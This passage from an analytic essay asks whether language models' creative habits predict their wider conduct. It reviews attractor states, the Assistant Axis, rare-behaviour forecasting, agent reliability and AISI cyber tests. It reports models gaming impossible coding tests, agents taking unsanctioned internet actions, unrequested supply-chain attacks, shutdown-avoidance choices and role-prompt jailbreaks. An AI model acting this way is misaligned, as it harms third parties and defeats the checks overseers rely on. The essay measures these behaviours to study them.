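The difference in measures alone could explain the conflict, because a model's stories can become more varied and still be closer to each other than to human ones. For example, if a new prompt increases the typical distance between the model's stories from 0.3 to 0.5 on some scale, their variety rises by two thirds. But if a typical human story is 0.8 away, each of the model's stories will still usually be closer to another of its own than to a human one. The Tulu model's poems show the same pattern in real data. Verbalized sampling nearly tripled their variety but still left it a third below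 the base model's.

The task probably matters too. A metaphor depends on one main choice, so an instruction that changes it changes the whole answer. A story combines many choices, and an instruction can change the names or the setting without changing the plot. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the poet prompt to models writing on the Reddit premises and apply both measures to the stories, but neither team did this. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect a good prompt to make short answers much more varied, but not to make stories as varied as those written by different people.

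### Forecasting without knowing the prompt

An operator that runs a model for other businesses can make some forecasts about its output without seeing the system prompts or the users' requests, because most differences between prompts probably matter little. Jiang and colleagues found that answers to paraphrases of a request were almost as similar to each other as answers to the same wording. The methods that widened the output all involve something users rarely do by accident, such as asking for probabilities or forbidding particular names.

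Deliberate changes by individual users also have little effect on the overall output. If Elara makes up 22% of characters under a plain prompt and one user in ten forbids the name, its overall share falls only to about 20%. A system prompt has a much larger effect because it applies to every request a service receives. If a business that accounts for half of all stories bans the name in its system prompt, the share falls to 11%, and another name that the business has never counted may become common.

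The operator can therefore be fairly confident that a model will repeat certain choices, less confident about which ones, and least confident about how often they will appear in any one service. The operator can narrow the range of plausible rates by sampling under varied, realistic system prompts and reporting the lowest and highest rates instead of one average. Most remedies reduce repetition, but some increase it, so the rate under a plain prompt is not a safe upper limit. Llama's shared names nearly tripled under a ban list, and in one combination of model and language, an instruction to avoid clichés raised the share of stories with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

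## Whether creative habits carry over to other conduct

An operator who can predict which names and openings a model will favour may also want to predict more important conduct, such as whether the model will admit that it can't do a task or keep refusing a dangerous request. A simple argument is that if a model is consistent in creative work, its other conduct should be consistent too, because the same training shaped both.

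Inferring a model's other conduct from its creative habits treats three kinds of regularity as one. A habit of content is a recurring name, image or subject, such as the name Elara or a lighthouse. A habit of manner is a recurring way of writing, such as a stock opening. A disposition is what the model tends to do when something is at stake, such as whether it reports or hides a failure.

A model's other dispositions probably depend more on circumstances than its creative habits do. The prompt "Write a story" gives no reason to prefer one name over another, so the choice depends on the model's own tendencies. Even if a model names every heroine Elara, its response to a dangerous request can change with a small difference in the user's stated purpose, the operator's instructions or the possible harm.

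### What follows from shared training

In Dhingra's framework, the task determines whether variation is good or bad. Developers also want variety in how models depict people, because a model that always describes the majority leaves everyone else out. A single request can call for both uniformity and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts and safe dosages every time, but also a range of treatments. Dhingra concludes that variation isn't an intrinsic trait of the model. If so, the fact that a model writes repetitive stories doesn't show that it is consistent in general.

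The same framework gives the argument some support, because training for one goal can affect the others. Dhingra cites the common view that safety training is partly why creative writing from models is so repetitive. If so, a developer that trains harder for safety might get both firmer refusals and more repetitive stories, and one would predict the other. But Dhingra offers no measurements, and training a model to imitate other models can also make its writing repetitive, which would be no reason to expect firm refusals. Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety this way, before any preference training.

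### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Two copies of a model talking to each other have no user or task to set the subject, so their conversations can reveal habits that extend beyond a single creative prompt. The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's researchers analysed 200 conversations in which two copies were given an open instruction, such as "You have complete freedom", and talked for 30 turns.

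In 90 to 100% of cases, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. The word "consciousness" appears in all 200 conversations, on average 96 times each, and "eternal" appears in all but one. The copies then thanked each other lavishly. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training for it. In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

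Some of the averages come from conversations that differed greatly. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times in all, but 2,725 of these uses were in a single conversation, and five out of six conversations had none. The set-up also affected how the conversations ended. When the copies could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual stage.

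The habit carried over to other settings. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific and sometimes harmful task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a covert network with "darknet nodes" and ended with Buddhist-style aphorisms. Someone who knew about the habit might have predicted the aphorisms, but not whether Claude would go along with the plan.

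The model reliably brought up consciousness, but its position on the subject was unstable. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, interviewed it about this for the system card. By default it expressed uncertainty, though simple changes to the prompt could make it claim to be a person or dismiss the idea that it might be conscious.

Anthropic also had the model choose between pairs of tasks. It showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task, but the topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, so the test could have missed an attraction to questions about consciousness. The model did avoid harmful tasks, ranking 87.2% of them below the option of doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of beneficial tasks. Its talk of cosmic unity gave no indication of this disposition, which Anthropic found by giving it choices that involved harm.

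### Later models and other developers

Anthropic reported on more models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The end states had changed:

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Strings of celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
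| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The blissful ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1 and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The subjects also changed. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's notes on the card, Sonnet 4 talked mostly about consciousness, while Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its own words were a performance.

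The same system card allows a rough comparison between conversational habits and the disposition to avoid harm. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview usually end their conversations differently, but when Anthropic sent them requests that break its rules, they gave harmless answers 99.3% and 97.8% of the time, respectively. These rates are close, though Mythos Preview failed about three times as often (2.2% compared with 0.7%). Knowing how the models end conversations would not have led anyone to predict either the similarity or the difference. Anthropic is unsure whether its models' habits amount to personalities or only to trained stylistic tendencies.

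Models from other companies also have end states. The 2026 Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that began with five open prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and frameworks. When two copies of it were prompted to talk about climbing, they began with climbing styles and ended up repeating one sentence about gym grades to each other. A system prompt that forbade frameworks delayed the habit, but by turn 22 the copies had built another decision procedure. With both the ban and the climbing prompt, they stayed on climbing in all three runs but analysed slips and falls as chains of causes.

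This is good evidence that a model's habitual manner can persist despite a change of subject and a direct instruction. However, it comes from one person's reading of a few transcripts, and two Olmo models showed no clear end state. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether GPT-5.2's engineering shows what it prefers, since no user was steering. Another replied that small biases at each step could lead to the same place, just as someone may finish a bowl of crisps without wanting to. In Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states*, the end states of DeepSeek V3 also depended considerably on the content of the opening conversation.

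Ko and Geiping (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two copies of each of seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part in shorter debates. The researchers embedded each reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic to reduce the topic's influence. The embeddings began close together and ended in regions that differed by model. The pattern was similar when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeats of selected debates ended in similar places.

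Ko and Geiping's main score for this separation is weaker evidence than it seems. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the model's own spread. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models reach it, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But as in the earlier formula for the distance between two models, this distance includes the spread of both models as well as the gap between their centres, so the score can't be less than 1. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The maps of the debates and the repeated runs are better support.

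Ko and Geiping also paired different models. The two models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it usually does and 1 means that it ends where its partner usually does, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Two identical models would average 0.5 by chance, so the difference between models is more informative than the values. Haiku often comments on the conversation, and its partners began to do so more often. A forecast based on conversations between copies of the same model will therefore be less accurate when the partner is a different model.

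After each turn in these debates, the models also answered a questionnaire about their stance. Grok's replies for and against a proposal became similar in style, ending up close together in the embedding, but its stated positions stayed apart.

### How firmly a model stays in character

Inferring a model's conduct from its stories assumes that the same character produces both. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly models keep to the character of a helpful assistant. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because their method requires access to activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

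The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per role. They calculated another vector from the model's answers in its usual character. The Assistant Axis is that vector minus the average role vector, so a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

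Lu and colleagues also found a similar direction without that subtraction, by looking for the one in which the role vectors differ most. It has reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other, and the roles fell along it in almost the same way in all three models. Pushing a model along the direction also changes its conduct. After a push away from the assistant end, Qwen, in the role of an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

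That prose sounds much like what Claude writes late in its conversations with itself. Lu and colleagues did not study Claude, so the resemblance may be superficial. If it isn't, the bliss state is a regular departure from the assistant character and poor evidence of how the assistant behaves at work.

To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed close to its normal character when the user wanted help with coding or writing. It moved away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. Individual messages showed more precisely what mattered:

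| Messages that kept the model in character | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Well-defined tasks | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Requests for editing | Requests for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures |

A model may keep its usual character when editing a story but drop it when a user asks for prose with a rougher, more ironic voice, so its character can vary even within creative work.

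The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written. This is fairly good news for a forecaster, because a drifting model is still responding to something observable. But the forecaster needs to know the conversation, which a collection of the model's stories doesn't include.

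Harmful answers were more likely when the model moved away from the assistant character. Lu and colleagues set up 2,750 opening exchanges in various roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The first reply's distance from the assistant character correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variance. The role also matters, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

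The researchers then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. It changes the activations h at several layers of the network according to

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes.

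Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get such answers. It did not lower the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In separate case studies, capping stopped Qwen from encouraging a simulated user's delusions and made Llama recognise a simulated user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress, which it had failed to do without capping.

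The remaining 40% shows that the axis captures only part of the tendency to refuse. Lu and colleagues chose their settings based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. They also note that none of the three models was among the most capable, none reasoned before answering, and simulated users may not behave like people.

### Fiction as evidence of a disposition

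An honest language model and a deceptive one should both be able to write a convincing story in which an artificial intelligence lies to its makers, so such a story is not good evidence that the model itself would lie. Writers give characters words that fit the plot, and language models learn from a great many such stories.

Bayes' rule shows how little the story adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. A deceptive model would write the lie 99% of the time when the plot calls for it, and an honest one 97% of the time. After reading the story, the reader should put the chance at

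0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.97) ≈ 10.2%

A choice that the prompt leaves open is somewhat better evidence. If a model made every artificial character a liar without being asked to, that would be worth knowing. But it could still be a storytelling habit, like GPT's tendency to write about gossip, with no connection to what the model does when given tools and a task.

Although fiction is weak evidence of what a model would do outside it, playing a role can strongly influence what the model does later in the same conversation. Lu and colleagues tested three models, which gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5% of a set of questions when asked the questions alone. When a prompt assigned a suitable role, such as an extremist who promotes violence, the rate was between 65.3 and 88.5%. Harmful answers matter even when given in character, because instructions for a crime are just as usable.

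A model can drop such a role quickly, as in an exchange described in the comments on the Alignment Forum post. At the end of a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one copy said it had been a human all along. When the author continued the conversation and asked whether this was true, the model repeated the claim. Asked to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it correctly said it was Claude. The author had seen this only once, and another reader suspected that the model had misread a formatting label.

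A proper comparison would give a model the same decision twice. In one version, the model would write a story about an assistant that finds an error in its own finished work and must decide whether to report it. In the other, the model would be that assistant, with real files and no sign of a story. If models whose characters confess also report their own errors more often, fiction would be some evidence of how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues come close to this comparison by asking models the same questions with and without a role, but they score only written answers, and the models take no actions.

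### Testing the link directly

If consistency in creative work indicates predictability more generally, models that vary less in creative work should also vary less in other conduct. Researchers could test this by measuring how much each model's stories repeat and how often its decisions change when a request is rerun or reworded. They would need about 30 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 with reasonable reliability, and more if several come from the same family.

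A correlation between how consistent models are in creative tasks and in other conduct could be due to model size. Jiang and colleagues found that larger models tend to repeat themselves more. If larger models also refuse dangerous requests more consistently, the two measures would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The Opus 4 system card shows what the second measurement could look like. Anthropic gave three models programming tasks that were impossible because of a hidden fault, and counted how often they gamed the task, for example by writing code that only appeared to pass the tests:

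| Model | Plain request | With an instruction not to game the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |

Sonnet 3.7 was by far the most consistent across the two wordings, and it behaved the worst. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 behaved identically by this count until the instruction changed. Testing the argument would require measuring how repetitive each model's stories are and comparing that with these differences.

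Versions of a single model would make an even cleaner test, because they share a base. One loose comparison of this kind goes against the argument. Karouzos and colleagues found that preference optimisation made Olmo 3 Instruct's answers less varied. In the Alignment Forum post, an Olmo model in conversation with itself repeated empty assistant phrases after supervised fine-tuning, but produced programming tutorials and fantasy fiction after preference optimisation. The same kind of training seems to have reduced variety in one setting and increased it in another. A proper test is still needed, because the two results may come from different Olmo models and the second is based on only a handful of conversations.

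## What repeated samples reveal about rare behaviour

The behaviour that worries operators most, such as giving out dangerous instructions or taking unauthorised actions, is usually rare and hard to predict from a model's typical answers. Suppose two models both call the hero of a story Marcus 99% of the time, but one of them also includes a real person's home address in one story in 10,000. A researcher who reads a few hundred stories from each will probably find them equally predictable. Measures of variety won't distinguish them either, because an answer that occurs once in 10,000 samples raises the effective number of answers by only about 0.1%.

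### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the probability that n independent samples all lack it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves open, one sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a behaviour never appears in 50 samples, we can rule out a true rate above 5.8% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate fewer than one such test in twenty would show no instances of it. The 5.8% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. For large samples, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of samples.

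| Samples without the behaviour | Highest rate still possible | Occurrences in a million uses at that rate | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly not appear in 50 samples, but an operator should expect it about 100 times in a million uses.

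Few studies of creative output are large enough to estimate the rates of rare behaviour well. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100, but it could still give other names up to 3% of the time. Hamilton and Mimno collected 5,000 stories per model, and a theme missing from all of a model's stories could still appear in up to 600 out of a million.

### Prompts that differ from the tested ones

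The calculation assumes that every sample comes from the same output distribution. In real use, prompts vary, and a behaviour may depend heavily on the prompt, as models' drift away from their assistant character did.

Suppose a model misbehaves half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. A tester who picks one prompt at random and samples it 10,000 times has a 99.9% chance of picking a harmless one and seeing no misbehaviour. A tester who sends 10,000 different prompts once each will see about five cases on average, and has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one. Spreading samples over many prompts is therefore better for finding rare misbehaviour, although studies of variety need many samples of the same prompt.

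Even the second tester's result holds only for the mix of prompts in the test. With that mix, a million uses would produce about 500 cases. If a new product made the dangerous kind of prompt ten times as common, the same model would produce about 5,000.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to forecast how high those probabilities will be.

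They take between 100 and 1,000 prompts and convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, they find the score at which S is 1/100,000 and convert it back into a probability. A straight line here means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is two thirds:

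| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast is still possible because the probabilities contain information that the sampled answers don't.

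The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in large samples tends towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, and support the choice with an intuitive argument and its fit to their data.

Their main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without drawing samples. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors.

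| What they forecast | Extending the line | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 tested | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tested | 20 | 300 |

A minority of very bad forecasts seems to account for much of the average error, which was a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

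In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and forecasts of when it would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where that probability had stayed below one half for every tested system prompt, the error rose to 0.14. A model's choice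 between two options may differ from what it does with real tools.

All these forecasts assume that the new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers adjust their requests when one fails, and customers find new uses, so this assumption can fail within days of deployment. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has compared such a forecast with real use. The line is fitted to ten points, so a few unusual prompts can also change its slope.

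Outsiders who can see only a model's text also face a practical obstacle, because the score is undefined when p is zero. They need at least ten prompts that have each produced the behaviour at least once, and they cannot extrapolate from a test in which it never appears.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An operator who knows how often a model fails may still not know whether its failures will be alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts:

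error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from inconsistency.

For multiple-choice questions they mainly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

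error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y gives the correct option a probability of 1, f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options in one sample, and f̄ is the geometric mean of f over many samples, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky conduct by AI systems. They usually drew at least 30 samples per question. On every task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

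Harder questions could lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A long chain of reasoning may therefore be a warning sign of inconsistency without causing it.

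Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. This share can rise even when a model varies less. For example, if bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence rises from 33% to 50%.

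Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For rare failures, though, their measure leans towards this conclusion by construction. In the software tasks, the model's code passes or fails each of a set of checks. If it passes one check in a share q of runs, then for that check

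- error = 1 − q
- bias² = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)

Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of exactly q, the share of runs that pass. A model whose code fails the check in one run out of 100 scores 99%. A model that lied to its operator in 1% of runs would also score 99%, even if every lie served the same purpose. The score shows that the failure is intermittent, but one has to read the failed runs to learn whether it is purposeful.

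The measure also can't be applied to a story, because bias is measured against a correct answer and a story has none. For open-ended questions about risk, Hägele and colleagues report only how much the embeddings of the answers varied. This variation again increased with the length of the reasoning.

Averaging several answers is one way to reduce variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging the probabilities from E samples cut the variance to about 1/E of that of a single sample and left the bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't work for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

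### Agents that repeat a task

Agents often vary between runs, even on routine work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, so the results may understate the variation at ordinary settings.

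Their score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. With so few runs the score has a floor above zero. An agent that succeeded on every task with a probability of one half would average 0.2.

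Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in their approach because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The researchers accept that such variety may be welcome in creative work and let users leave it out of the overall score.

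They also keep safety out of that score. Their safety measure is

1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

with severity running from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the worst. An agent that caused catastrophic harm in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and averaging that with other scores would hide the harm completely. In the customer-service tasks, recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Each model had only 130 ordinary runs there. Even if all 130 were clean and independent, the true rate of violations could still be 2.3%, and five runs of the same task are not fully independent.

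### Unsanctioned actions in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has counted instances of much more serious conduct. Its *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

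| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence, because those models averaged only about nine runs each, and zero occurrences in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

The rates for the other two models are also uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so counting the nine Mythos 5 runs as nine separate occurrences would overstate the evidence.

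The conditions were unusual too. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, but agents also took such actions in runs without that fault. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

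AISI then built a simulation, isolated from the outside world, to test for this kind of conduct. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If each model had about 50 runs, which would fit both percentages, GPT-5.5 could have a true rate close to Sol's and still show no attacks.

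If a behaviour occurs in 29.2% of runs, it most likely won't appear in a single run. It would be absent from all of five runs about 18% of the time, and from all of ten runs about 3% of the time. For Sol, it would be absent from all of ten runs about half the time.

The filters were off in this test as well. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even when AISI said explicitly that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

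The same model can be far more uniform by another measure. In a December 2026 test, AISI asked models to gain control of a hardened simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes imply a success rate of at least 76% at 95% confidence. The test had no safeguards or human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An observer could have predicted with some confidence that Astra would complete an assigned attack, but not whether it would launch an unrequested one in a particular run of the earlier test.

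The ranking of models can also reverse when the tasks change. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation of unrequested attacks, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 tasks in one of OpenAI's simulations, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate of roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks, a test of 50 such tasks would have about a 3% chance of producing a flag.

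Developers can also train away the particular behaviours a test counts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, noted that several specific kinds of misconduct had fallen from high rates in GPT-5.6 to nearly zero in Astra. Transformer quotes him as saying this suggests OpenAI is "papering over specific problems". The low rates don't show whether he is right, since a deeper change in the model's conduct would produce the same result. AISI's simulation has a related limit because the institute modelled it on earlier incidents. The institute says the problem of finding failures that no previous model has shown remains unsolved.
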